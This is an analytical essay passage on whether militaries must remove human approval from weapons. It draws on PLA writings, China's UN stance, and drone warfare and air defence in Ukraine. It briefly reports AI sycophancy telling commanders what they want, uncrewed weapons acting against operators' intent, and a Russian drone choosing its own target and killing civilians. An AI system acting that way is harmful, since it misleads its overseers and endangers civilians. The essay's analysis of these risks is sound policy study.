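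During the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command said Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters in early March. All six crew members survived. Later press reports blamed a Kuwaiti fighter pilot instead of a missile battery, so the case is poor evidence about automatic weapons. But the incident helps explain why Gallego's first question to Hegseth was about preventing friendly fire, including incidents that start with an AI system's targeting recommendation.

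### Why the same automation gets different results

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, which does similar work. Patriot crews learned to rely on the automatic mode and intervene when necessary. The Navy expected Aegis crews to stay in control, understand the rules they had activated, and use full automation sparingly. Kahn and colleagues concluded that an organisation's training and doctrine can affect automation bias as much as the machine's design.

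The comparison helps explain the 2003 deaths, but it doesn't prove that the Navy's approach is safer overall. The Vincennes and the Gettysburg were both Aegis ships, and the Vincennes killed far more people than Patriot did in Iraq. Patriot crews tended to accept their system's errors, whereas the Vincennes crew overlooked correct data from its system. The two systems also work in different conditions, since a battery in Kuwait had thousands of friendly aircraft passing overhead, while a destroyer may spend weeks under a nearly empty sky.

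Training matters in either case, and automation may increase the need for it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot for the Army for decades, warned in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. The crew can stop the weapon but doesn't know when it should. The warning applies to the drone defences that the Pentagon wants to buy and field faster under a memo described in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). A base can install an automatic gun in days, but its operators will need much longer to learn to recognise when a target might be a friendly helicopter.

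## What Chinese military sources say about removing human judgment

Most people who expect an adversary to remove the human from its weapons are thinking of China. Officers in China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), write a great deal about "intelligentized warfare", their term for war built on AI and autonomous systems. Much of this writing is about replacing people, which can mean several things. A pilot who moves from a cockpit to a bunker has left the front line but still decides whom to attack. When software drafts a staff officer's plan in seconds, a commander can still read and reject it. Neither change supports Premise 2, which requires evidence that the PLA intends to let weapons choose targets and fire without a person's approval.

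### Which evidence should count most

Some kinds of evidence about the PLA's intentions deserve much more weight than others. A reasonable ranking, from strongest to weakest, is:

1. Orders and official doctrine, which officers have to follow.
2. Equipment in service, which shows what the PLA could do. As Kendall points out, though, outsiders can't easily tell whether a person or the software fires a weapon.
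3. Training, because troops tend to fight the way they have practised.
4. Diplomatic statements, which the government approves but writes for foreign readers.
5. Essays by officers, which show what the PLA is willing to discuss in public.
6. Remarks by arms-makers, who know their products but want to sell them.

Almost all the public evidence comes from the bottom half of this list. China does not appear to have published an equivalent of Directive 3000.09. Bresnick (2024) writes in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that the PLA has released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare and keeps its definitions of the term deliberately vague.

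The PLA may have rules that it hasn't published, since it keeps many of its regulations secret. When the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces, issued new guidelines for joint operations in 2020, it did not publish the text. But a secret rule can't reassure American planners, because they can't tell whether it exists.

*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, an essay by Rong and Hu in the armed forces' official newspaper, *PLA Daily*, discusses war after the arrival of AI with the full range of human abilities. Their seniority gives the essay more weight. Both are at the National Defense University college that trains China's most senior commanders. Hu Xiaofeng has held the rank of major general and was the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. The essay's translator argues that when Hu writes on this subject, "it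 is not futurism". But the essay is not an order, just as General Murray's remarks doubting that people could keep up with drone swarms are not a substitute for the Pentagon's directive.

### Three much-quoted claims

Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the PLA, made the phrase "battlefield singularity" well known by using it as the title of a 2017 report for CNAS. The idea came from Chen Hanghui of the PLA's Army Command College, who wrote in 2016 that combat might become too fast for the human mind, so that people would have to hand most decisions to machines. This is very close to hyperwar. But Chen was predicting where technology would take armies in general, and writers at military colleges don't set the PLA's rules on who may fire its weapons.

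Zeng Yi, a senior executive at the state-owned arms-maker Norinco, spoke in October 2018 at the Xiangshan Forum, China's main defence conference. Gregory Allen, an American analyst, quoted the speech in a 2019 paper for CNAS. The most repeated line, that in future battles "there will be no people fighting", describes a front line without soldiers, which remote-controlled machines could achieve. Zeng also made two more relevant predictions, that AI might take over a command structure that people now dominate and that lethal autonomous weapons would be common by 2025. That year has passed with no apparent public evidence that the PLA routinely lets lethal weapons choose their own targets. Norinco would also profit if customers believed the predictions.

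People often cite the Blowfish A3 as a Chinese weapon that kills by itself. It is a small helicopter drone that can carry a machine gun, made by Ziyan, a company in Zhuhai. In November 2019 Mark Esper, then the US defense secretary, said that Chinese companies were selling drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including for lethal strikes. Reports usually quote Ziyan's advertising for an earlier model, the Blowfish A2, which could supposedly carry out "targeted precision strikes" autonomously.

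That description would fit a drone that flies to a point its operator has marked and fires at it, but also one that searches a street and chooses whom to attack. The advertisement shows that a Chinese company thought foreign buyers wanted autonomy, but it is poor evidence of what the drone can do and even poorer evidence of how the PLA would use it.

### Speed and striking first

Surveys of Chinese military writing are better evidence than single quotations, because they show how common a view is. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), a study for the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organisation, covers 52 articles published in Chinese official media between October 2017 and December 2020. *PLA Daily* published 69 percent of them. Authors at the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's highest institute for military research, wrote more than a quarter of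 the 52.

Some of these authors made arguments similar to Kendall's, expecting AI to cut decision times from seconds to milliseconds or less. One cited the Go program AlphaGo's 2016 win over the champion Lee Sedol and concluded that similar systems would take people "out of the loop" in war. But only a minority expected machines to replace people completely. Most thought people would stay in command, especially of the largest decisions, but have only limited control over machines in the fighting itself.

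The writers disagreed about how limited human control should be. Two would have people assign the targets and missions, after which the weapons would scout, strike and assess the damage by themselves. Another wanted commanders at every level to make decisions personally, and thought giving machines total autonomy would be "a disaster for the whole human race". A US commander could follow either approach under Directive 3000.09.

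Pollpeter and Kerrigan also suggest that the PLA may try to strike first with autonomous systems, but their sources are more mixed. For the general claim that AI makes first strikes easier, they cite a 2018 article on the ethics of intelligentized warfare, which may have been meant as a warning. A 2019 article on a PLA website was more enthusiastic, and called the ability to strike first the "eternal winning mechanism" in war. Another author imagined hiding autonomous weapons across a wide area long before using them in a surprise attack.

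A country that plans to strike first has less need to remove human judgment, though, because its leaders choose the day and its officers can study the targets for months. A Chinese first strike would leave American crews very little time, which supports premise 1, but Chinese officers could approve every target beforehand.

Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, read all the articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023, about 370 in total. Takagi is a colonel in Japan's army. Of these articles, 132 discussed military AI, including 40 that dealt with decision-making and 27 with uncrewed weapons. Some authors expected AI to take over decisions in three phases:

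1. AI helps commanders decide, for example by finding similar battles in history.
2. AI writes reconnaissance plans, firing plans and eventually whole operational plans, following a commander's guidance.
3. AI runs the process from planning to combat and dominates decisions on the battlefield.

Takagi found support in these articles for the view that AI would probably reach the final phase. One reason was that AI had outscored 90 percent of the people who took the US bar exam, so it might also surpass most commanders. This argument is weak because an exam has known answers and nobody tries to deceive the candidate. Another reason was that only AI might be able to defeat an enemy's AI, which is essentially Kendall's view. This shows that some Chinese authors accept the whole argument, but not that the PLA has adopted it.

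### Human command in *PLA Daily*

Takagi also found many warnings in the same year's articles. Authors feared that uncrewed weapons might act against their operators' intentions or start a war by accident, and that fighting could move faster than political leaders could decide, escalating a crisis before anyone could stop it. Some wanted to keep a human in the loop because a machine that doesn't understand the laws of war might kill innocent people. Takagi counted the articles on each use of AI but not the ones that warned about it, so the study doesn't establish which view was more common.

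These warnings are a change from the earlier survey, in which Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no discussion of how a first strike might escalate a war. The PLA may have become more worried by 2023, or a larger sample may have included more cautious authors.

On 31 December 2024, *PLA Daily* published an article arguing that AI could not replace human decisions on the battlefield. The article said AI should remain "a tool guided by human judgment", according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). One reason was accountability. The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025) reported a second reason, that human commanders can respond creatively to an enemy's weaknesses while AI stays within limits set by its algorithms.

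The article is less restrictive than it sounds. According to The Week, the PLA prefers a model in which humans plan and AI executes. A commander could plan an attack on every armoured vehicle in a valley, and drones could then find and destroy them one at a time. The commander would have exercised judgment, but nobody would have approved each shot. Masafumi Iida of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies has found a similar mixture in Chinese writing, in which people and machines share decision-making. That could put a person in the loop or on the loop.

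*China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) reports the largest count, based on a search of more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026. The number stating that a human commander has final authority over operations that use AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, a 3.4-fold increase. The number of articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, so most of the increase came from the newspaper discussing the subject more often. Still, the newspaper continued to insist on human command as enthusiasm for AI grew.

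Lim's keyword count doesn't distinguish carefully argued articles from those that repeat a slogan. *PLA Daily* also prints nothing without official permission, so the count shows what the institution has repeatedly endorsed but not what officers privately believe. Lim notes that the newspaper's version of human command allows humans to be on the loop or out of it, as long as commanders set limits on the machine and keep the authority to intervene, so an officer could agree with all 153 articles and still set a ship's guns to fire automatically.

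### What the Party wants from machines

The Communist Party has its own reason to resist giving machines control. Since Mao Zedong's time it has insisted on commanding the army, and a leader who fears disloyal generals may be just as wary of software that starts fighting by itself. *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander* reports that China forbids AI to lead its armed forces. Scientists at a National Defense University college have built an AI commander that leads virtual forces in war simulations, but they confine it to the laboratory.

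This is good evidence that Xi Jinping, China's president and chairman of the Central Military Commission, won't let a machine decide whether to invade Taiwan. It is much weaker evidence that he won't let a missile battery fire automatically, because a political leader can allow that and still make every major decision, as American presidents have done with the Phalanx.

The Party's distrust of its officers could also lead it to rely more on machines. By August 2026, investigations and dismissals had left only two members on the seven-member commission, Xi and an officer who had spent his career investigating misconduct. Lim cites Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who argue that China's leaders may want AI to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Their evidence includes thousands of PLA requests to suppliers. But none of the 52 articles in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's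 survey proposed using AI for this purpose, and Lim finds almost no support for the idea in *PLA Daily*.

The PLA's requests to suppliers are better evidence of what it wants to buy than newspaper articles are, but the software they describe is often meant to help people decide, and a general who approves a computer's plan is still in the loop. The plan may be bad, though, if it relies on false reports. Lim thinks officers who have watched their superiors disappear may exaggerate their units' readiness, and that these exaggerations could end up in the data the AI uses. Systems that rely mainly on sensors, such as those for tracking submarines, would be affected much less.

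Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that *PLA Daily* has also published a warning about AI that tells its users what they want to hear. Such a system might confidently recommend an attack to a commander who already wants one. A person would still formally make the decision, but that check would be worth little.

### Weapons, swarms and technical obstacles

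China already has some weapons that can attack without a person approving each shot. Its larger warships carry radar-guided guns that work much like the American Phalanx. In the 1990s it bought Israel's radar-hunting Harpy drones, and it has since displayed a similar Chinese drone. So premise 2 is true in a narrow sense, though the United States has automatic guns too.

Drone swarms could extend autonomy much further. China showed several types of uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and submarines at a military parade in September 2025. In January 2026, state television showed a test in which one soldier supervised about 200 drones. If the soldier needed five seconds to approve each drone's target, approving all of them would take nearly 17 minutes. In a real attack, the soldier would probably have to approve targets in groups or let the drones choose them.

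We can't tell from the broadcast which of these the PLA intends. A swarm of 200 drones can fly in coordination without being able to tell a tank from a tractor. State television also has a reason to show only tests that went well.

Chinese experts have been frank about the difficulties. Bresnick examined 59 Chinese journal articles, published between 2020 and 2022, that discussed obstacles to using AI and related technologies in war. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of them, and engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16. Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead. They raised several problems that matter for weapons that choose targets:

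- The PLA has not fought a war for more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training AI.
- Some of its data is still on paper.
- Exercises are less intense than real combat, and a weapon trained on them may behave differently in a war.
- Sensors have trouble telling military ships from civilian ones in crowded waters.
- People may be unable to understand or fully control what an AI system does.

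The problem with ships matters especially in a war over Taiwan, because the strait is full of merchant and fishing vessels. A Chinese commander who let drones pick their own targets there might sink Chinese ships. This gives the PLA a practical reason to keep people involved in choosing targets, whatever its ethical views.

Bresnick's experts doubted that the PLA's communications could carry enough data quickly and reliably during a war. If a drone can't send its video to an operator, the PLA has to call off the attack or let the drone decide. Poor data links could therefore make Chinese weapons more autonomous than their designers would like.

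These articles are now at least four years old. The Pentagon's latest annual report, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), found that Chinese language models had narrowed the gap with American ones in 2024. Better models can help with planning and intelligence, but they can't supply combat experience. The Pentagon also reported that AI and uncrewed systems increasingly appear in PLA exercises, but it didn't report that the PLA trains its forces to fire without human approval.

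### China's position at the United Nations

In 2018 China told the United Nations that it would support a ban on using "fully autonomous lethal weapon systems", which sounds stricter than the American position. It then defined these weapons so narrowly that hardly any would qualify. In its view, such a weapon has five characteristics:

1. It is lethal.
2. No human intervenes or has control at any stage of its task.
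3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills regardless of conditions, situations or targets.
5. It can learn and expand its own abilities beyond what people expect.

A drone that hunted soldiers through a city for a week would fall outside this definition if its operators could switch it off or if it couldn't learn. In 2022 China called weapons with the five characteristics "unacceptable" and proposed a separate category of acceptable ones. These could be highly autonomous if they stayed under human control and people could suspend them at any time. The Phalanx in automatic mode would probably be acceptable with a sailor at the console.

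Pollpeter and Kerrigan concluded that China's 2018 position would allow the vast majority of autonomous weapons and do little to restrict their use, so China's support for a ban is weak evidence of restraint. But the narrow definition doesn't prove that China plans to remove people from its weapons. A government might want to keep its options open, as the United States did when it opposed a ban and left "appropriate" undefined in its directive.

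President Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement on keeping nuclear decisions under human control doesn't cover conventional weapons.

### The 2026 Xiangshan Forum

Chinese leaders have continued to endorse human control in general terms. Xi told an AI conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 that AI must always be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). He was speaking about AI as a whole and set no rule for weapons.

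The Xiangshan Forum met in Beijing two months later, with about 2,000 officers, diplomats and academics from 100 countries, including a senior Pentagon official. Defence Minister Dong Jun called for more dialogue on AI, according to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* (2026). Many of the more specific warnings came from foreign guests. Pakistan's defence secretary, Muhammad Ali, said technology was "compressing the strategic timeline". Jurg Lauber, a vice-president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, said the need for human control over force was becoming "more pressing" as weapons grew more autonomous, according to Chu's *AI military risks spark concern at China security conference* (2026). These remarks are evidence of international concern, but they don't bind the PLA.

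A commentary in *PLA Daily* on 15 September, the day the forum began, comes closer to a Chinese military view. In *聚焦第十三届北京香山论坛* ("Focus on the 13th Beijing Xiangshan Forum"), Xie (2026) warned that losing control of autonomous systems could escalate a conflict, and wrote that technological progress must always remain under human control. The statement has some weight because Xie works at the Academy of Military Sciences, but Xie was describing a consensus among delegates at earlier forums and didn't present it as a rule for Chinese troops.

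Some Chinese experts want a direct agreement with Washington. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, said at an event in Beijing that summer that China and the United States should lead in writing the rules (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*). Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, thought a global convention was unrealistic for now and suggested that the two countries consider a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define. A moratorium might be easier to agree on than a ban, but Kendall's hidden switch would be a problem for it too, unless outsiders could observe when a threshold was crossed.

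### American plans as a reason for speed

Chinese authors often justify military AI by pointing to the United States, much as American officials point to China. China's 2019 defence white paper accused the United States of pursuing "absolute military superiority" and warned that China faced "technology surprise" and a growing technological gap. As an official government document, it carries more weight than an officer's essay. Kania found in 2017 that American military programmes strongly influenced the PLA's early thinking about AI.

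One author in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample thought the American X-37B spaceplane and two experimental hypersonic vehicles could let the United States seize the initiative in a war. Several papers in Bresnick's study described American tests of military AI and argued that the United States was still ahead of China. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors.

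Some Chinese authors hold false beliefs about the United States. One claimed, citing unnamed media reports, that US forces used a brain-control weapon in 2007 to make a large number of Iraqi insurgents surrender. An American who read only the most alarming Chinese articles could form an equally distorted picture of the PLA. In the payoff table where each side does best by copying the other, such mistakes could lead both to automate when neither wanted to.

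Not every Chinese author concluded that China should hurry. In 2019 Yuan Yi wrote in *PLA Daily* that the major powers had a special responsibility for international rules. Yuan wanted one of them to be the first to promise not to develop highly automated weapons or use them offensively, but didn't name a country. No major power is publicly known to have made such a promise.

### Ambition, doctrine, capability and wartime behaviour

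Premise 2 combines several claims that need different evidence. The evidence that China wants military AI is strong. Xi called on the PLA to speed up intelligentization in 2017, and it has since spent heavily on AI for uncrewed systems, intelligence, cyber operations and planning. But an army can want AI for all of these and still want a person to approve attacks. Chinese military authors openly disagree about whether machines should eventually take over that decision.

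Experts also disagree about doctrine. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) argues that the PLA made a decisive change in the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a National Defense University textbook that treats intelligentized warfare as the main form of future conflict. The Pentagon's report found that the PLA was still developing its theory, doctrine and operational concepts for such a war. Both can be right, because a textbook can describe the kind of war officers should expect without setting the rule a battery commander must follow on who may approve a shot. Testing premise 2 would require knowing that rule.

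China can probably automate the last seconds of a ship's defence and attacks on radars. There is much less evidence that its weapons can reliably find and identify other targets by themselves. Other steps may also delay the PLA more than human approval does. The Pentagon expects that during a missile and air campaign against Taiwan, the PLA would struggle to assess the damage quickly enough to recommend further strikes, because its services would have to coordinate closely. Removing the final human approval might save a few seconds, but it would not speed up that assessment.

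Wartime behaviour is the hardest to predict. A government might abandon its promise of human control after losing a dozen ships, or turn off the full autonomy it had planned for after its drones attacked their own side. American forces therefore have good reason to prepare for Chinese weapons that fire without approval. But an American official who says that China *will* remove the human is making a prediction that no publicly known Chinese order, doctrine or exercise confirms.

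## Whether the more autonomous side has been winning recent wars

If the faster side wins (premise 3), recent wars should show some sign of it. Ukraine is the best place to look, because both armies use enormous numbers of drones and have been making them more autonomous, though speed is only one of their reasons.

### Three reasons to automate a weapon

Kendall's reason is reaction time: the person approves the shot too late. Jamming is a different problem, because a pilot who has lost the radio link can't control the drone at all, however quickly they think. An army may also have more drones than people to fly them. Each problem has at least one remedy that keeps a person's approval:

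| Reason to automate | What goes wrong | Remedy that keeps the person |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | The shot comes too late | Earlier detection, or one approval for a whole group |
| Jamming | The drone can't receive orders | A cable, or choosing the target before the link fails |
| Shortage of operators | Drones wait for pilots | Software that flies the drone and asks a person only about the target |

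Only reaction time supports the machine-speed argument. An army that ignored jamming or ran out of pilots could lose, but not because a person took too long to approve each shot. If an army would still remove the person even with perfect radio links and unlimited pilots, its reason is probably speed.

### Who flies the drones in Ukraine

Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024, and its forces began buying 10,000 with AI, about 0.5 percent of that number, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar for CSIS, a Washington think tank. Bondar estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025, Breaking Defense reported. No public count appears to show whether it reached that share. Even if it did, a pilot would still have flown most of those drones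 for most of the flight.

Scharre told Rodriguez in October 2025 that people flew most of the drones in Ukraine by remote control. Hauschild (2026) reported in *Race to build drone swarms could decide Ukraine, says Petraeus* that this was still true in September 2026. The Ukrainian news agency UNN reported the same month that AI could help a drone navigate and recognise targets under jamming but couldn't yet fully replace the operator (*Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, "Without GPS and constant communication"). Small drones carrying explosives now cause around 80 percent of battlefield casualties, according to the Kyiv Independent (2026), so drones flown by people probably cause most casualties.

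Attacks reported as "unmanned" can still depend on human operators. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. People steered the machines remotely in the attack, which CSIS calls the first fully unmanned operation.

### The last kilometre

The most important automation in Ukraine so far covers the end of the flight. A small module with a camera and a chip, which CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* describes, lets an ordinary drone finish an attack by itself:

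1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target while watching its video.
2. Software helps the pilot recognise objects in the picture, and the pilot picks one.
3. The software locks on to that object and follows it from one video frame to the next.
4. It steers the drone into the object, even if the radio link fails on the way.

This raised the share of drones that hit their target from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, according to CSIS, so that one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. The figures come from a study based on interviews with officers and with manufacturers, who want to sell the modules. A hit could also mean landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target. Still, exaggeration by manufacturers is unlikely to explain all of such a large improvement.

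Bondar attributes it to jamming and to pilots' lack of skill. The software doesn't need a stable link, and soldiers can learn to use it in half an hour to a day. Neither explanation involves a person deciding too slowly. In combat, after the pilot has chosen the target, the software can lock on from about 1 km away on average. A drone flying at 100 km per hour covers that distance in 36 seconds.

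Russia's Tyuvik attack drone divides the work in much the same way. Its developers say it strikes autonomously after an operator has chosen the target, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. So the best evidence that autonomy wins fights in Ukraine comes from weapons with a human in the loop, and it supports automating the steering but not the choice of target.

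Ukraine has also countered jamming without autonomy, by using fibre-optic drones. Their pilots control them through a thin cable, so there is no radio signal to jam. By September 2026 these made up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%*). Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov had called them a key strike tool in April (RBC-Ukraine, *Ukraine overcomes critical obstacle to using fiber-optic drones*). Their growing use suggests that slow human decisions were not the National Guard's main problem, since a human still controls each drone. But the cable limits how far a drone can fly, and it doesn't reduce the number of pilots needed.

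### Petraeus and the shortage of pilots

David Petraeus, a former head of the CIA, made a stronger claim for autonomy in September 2026. He told The Sunday Times that defenders could take down 90 percent of today's drones, but that there was "no defence" against drone swarms and whoever got them first "will have made a leap forward".

His reason was mainly the supply of pilots. A pilot now has to sit with a joystick for 30 to 60 minutes per flight, and swarms would let an army put far more drones in the air. But suppose a flight takes 45 minutes and approving its target takes 30 seconds. If software did all the flying, one person could approve 90 targets in the time one flight now takes. Removing the approval too would save only about another 1 percent of the original work. It would matter much more if all 90 drones reached their targets at once, because most would have to wait for approval.

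Scharre's reason for swarms has more to do with speed. He told Rodriguez that ten thousand drones that cooperate, attack from several directions at once and react together to the enemy are very different from ten thousand that each hunt alone. No staff could coordinate that by hand. A commander might still choose which enemy unit the swarm attacks, but could hardly approve each drone's part in the attack.

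Petraeus's claim that there is "no defence" against such a swarm is a prediction, because nobody has yet had to defend against one. In the 2025 study, CSIS found only small experiments, and a Ukrainian defence source told Hauschild that large AI-enabled swarms were not currently achievable. Petraeus could still be right if swarms made raids much bigger. If 5,000 drones attacked a defender with 2,000 interceptors, and each interceptor could destroy only one drone, at least 3,000 would get through even if a computer launched every interceptor instantly.

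### Drones that have chosen their own targets

Russia and Ukraine have both reportedly killed people with drones that picked their own targets. The earlier case was a Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, said the quadcopters flew to the front line and then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they were to find and attack any target in a set area. InternetUA (2026) reported that drones with human pilots later found a couple of dead Russian soldiers there.

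Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the test as unconfirmed. Hauschild says ten drones were used, but nobody has said how many found a target or how well human pilots would have done. Ukraine also seems to have tried this only once, and it would probably have tried again if the results had been spectacular.

The Russian case has better evidence. On 6 July 2026 a drone exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026), citing The New York Times, reports that operators had sent the drone to the station, where it used AI to select a target. Its makers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks, but it failed to get round a nearby building to reach one. *Fully autonomous Russian drone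 kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has caused without a human in the loop.

The Zaporizhzhia attack supports premise 2, because Russia did remove the human from the loop, but it doesn't support premise 3. The drone missed, and its target was a petrol station, which doesn't move, so the operators had no need to save seconds. Specialists who examined other Russian drones with the same kind of computer found no remote-control antennas, so those drones had no control link to jam.

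Philip Breedlove, a retired US general and former NATO supreme commander in Europe, might not count either case. "There are no truly autonomous weapons," he told The Cipher Brief in 2024, because people choose the area and the kind of target, teach the machine to recognise it and set the rules for attacking. He accepted that some weapons then kill targets "that they autonomously recognize". Under Directive 3000.09, such weapons are autonomous, so Breedlove was disagreeing only about what to call them.

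His point about control is still good. The Russian operators had limited the drone to one kind of object at one petrol station, leaving it little to select, whereas the Ukrainian drones could attack anything in their area. Breedlove also warned that such weapons are bad at "seeing the bus full of school children" about to pass the target, and he expected adversaries to care less about this weakness than the United States does.

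### How defenders have done against mass raids

Russia's long-range drone raids test whether a defence that relies heavily on people can cope with large numbers of drones. Ukraine uses missiles, aircraft, jamming, gun crews and interceptor drones, which chase and destroy other drones. The share of long-range drones it stopped fell from 98 percent in February 2025 to 80 percent in October, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine's "counter-UAS interception rate fell from 84% in November to 81% in December"*. It then recovered to more than 90 percent in March 2026, according to the official count in the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine's air defense intercepted over 90% of drones in March*.

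That month Russia launched 982 drones and missiles within 24 hours, and Ukraine said it stopped 931 of them (Euromaidan Press' *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*). Fedorov said that deliveries of interceptor drones had risen 2.6-fold in four months and that the share of Shaheds, Russia's main long-range attack drones, brought down by interceptors had doubled (Ukrinform's *Shahed drone interception rate doubled over past four months*).

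Bigger raids weren't always more successful. In some of the largest raids of 2025, only about 5 percent of the drones hit anything, compared with 40 to 50 percent on days when Russia sent 100 to 200, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*. But many of those large raids went deep into Ukraine, and drones on long routes pass more defences.

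Russia then sent faster, jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June 2026 and 1,500 in July (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi 2026, *A war of drones*). By August they made up as many as two-thirds of the drones in some raids (Rozouvan 2026, *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages*). In September Ukraine was shooting down only 55 percent of them (Zoria 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). In one week of late November it shot down 77 percent of them and 91 percent of other drones (Vivdych 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). By early December it was shooting down 80 percent of the jet-powered drones, and Mykhailo Drapatyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, called the remaining 20 percent "a bloody awful situation" (Fenbert 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

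So speed did help the attacker, but it was the drone's flight speed. Suppose radar detects two drones 20 km away, a propeller drone flying at 50 metres per second and a jet drone flying at 120. They arrive in 400 and 167 seconds. A 15-second human decision uses 4 percent of the time available against the propeller drone and 9 percent against the jet, which still leaves two and a half minutes to stop the jet. An interceptor that flies at 90 metres per second can catch the propeller drone from behind but not the jet, however early it takes off.

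These rates come from Ukraine's own armed forces, and they don't show how many shots a person approved. Some interceptors may have steered themselves at the end of their flight, and some missile batteries may have been in automatic mode. The raids also used many separate drones rather than true swarms. Still, the figures show that large numbers alone haven't yet overwhelmed a defence in which people do much of the work.

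### Why the results seldom isolate decision speed

Ballistic missiles are the best example of how something other than autonomy can decide the result. In April 2026 Ukraine stopped 89 percent of drones but only 17 percent of ballistic missiles, down from an average of 37 percent in the first quarter, according to the German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026). From September to November it stopped 8 percent (NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months*). Ukrainian crews are unlikely to have become four times slower within a year, so human speed probably doesn't explain the difference. The foundation suggests that a shortage of American interceptors, after heavy use in the Iran war, may have contributed, and by summer it reported that the shortage was getting worse.

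On the ground, Russian advances largely stalled in 2026, and the Kyiv Independent gives much of the credit to Ukrainian drones. It would be hard to credit their autonomy in particular, because the two armies differ in other ways. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Drapatyi's predecessor, had said that Ukraine had 1.5 times as many FPV drones (small drones that pilots fly by watching live video) as Russia, according to Online.UA's *Ukrainian Defense Forces outperform Russian Army in FPV drones*. Russia planned to make more than 7 million of them in 2026, 3 million more than the year before, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year*. The armies also differ in jamming, intelligence and tactics, and all of these change from month to month.

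A side with more drones can get more hits even if human approval lowers its hit rate. Suppose Blue has a human approve every target and hits with 20 percent of its drones, while Red skips approval and hits with 25 percent. If Blue launches 1,500 drones and Red launches 1,000, Blue gets 300 hits and Red gets 250. An observer might think approval had helped Blue, although Blue would have gotten 75 more hits without it.

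Other recent wars have the same problem. American ships in the Red Sea were far better equipped than the Houthis, and the United States had AI to help choose targets in Iran but also had many more aircraft. Ukraine poses a further problem because both sides mostly keep a person in the loop, so the war can't show what happens when one side removes the person.

### What a fair test would look like

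A fair test would compare two forces that were alike in everything except the approval step. Kendall's switch makes this easier than it sounds, since the same weapon can wait for a person or fire by itself. Crews with the same radar, software, interceptors and training would defend a base against the same raids. An organiser would assign them at random to one of three rules:

1. A person approves each shot.
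2. A person approves fire at each group of attackers.
3. The weapon fires automatically within limits that a person set beforehand.

The raids should vary in size and warning time, because requiring approval might do no harm with 400 seconds of warning but a great deal with ten. Some should include jamming, and some should include friendly aircraft and airliners, so that the automatic weapon has a chance to make the mistakes that a person is there to prevent. The attackers should also be allowed to adapt. The organiser would then count the drones stopped, the interceptors wasted and the friendly aircraft hit.

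Such a test needs many drones. If automatic fire stopped 85 percent and individual approval stopped 80 percent, the organiser would need about 900 attacking drones under each rule to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If the rates were 90 and 70 percent, about 60 under each rule would be enough. Drones in the same raid tend to succeed or fail together, so both figures would have to be higher. Most of the raids would therefore have to take place in a simulator, with some live trials to check it.

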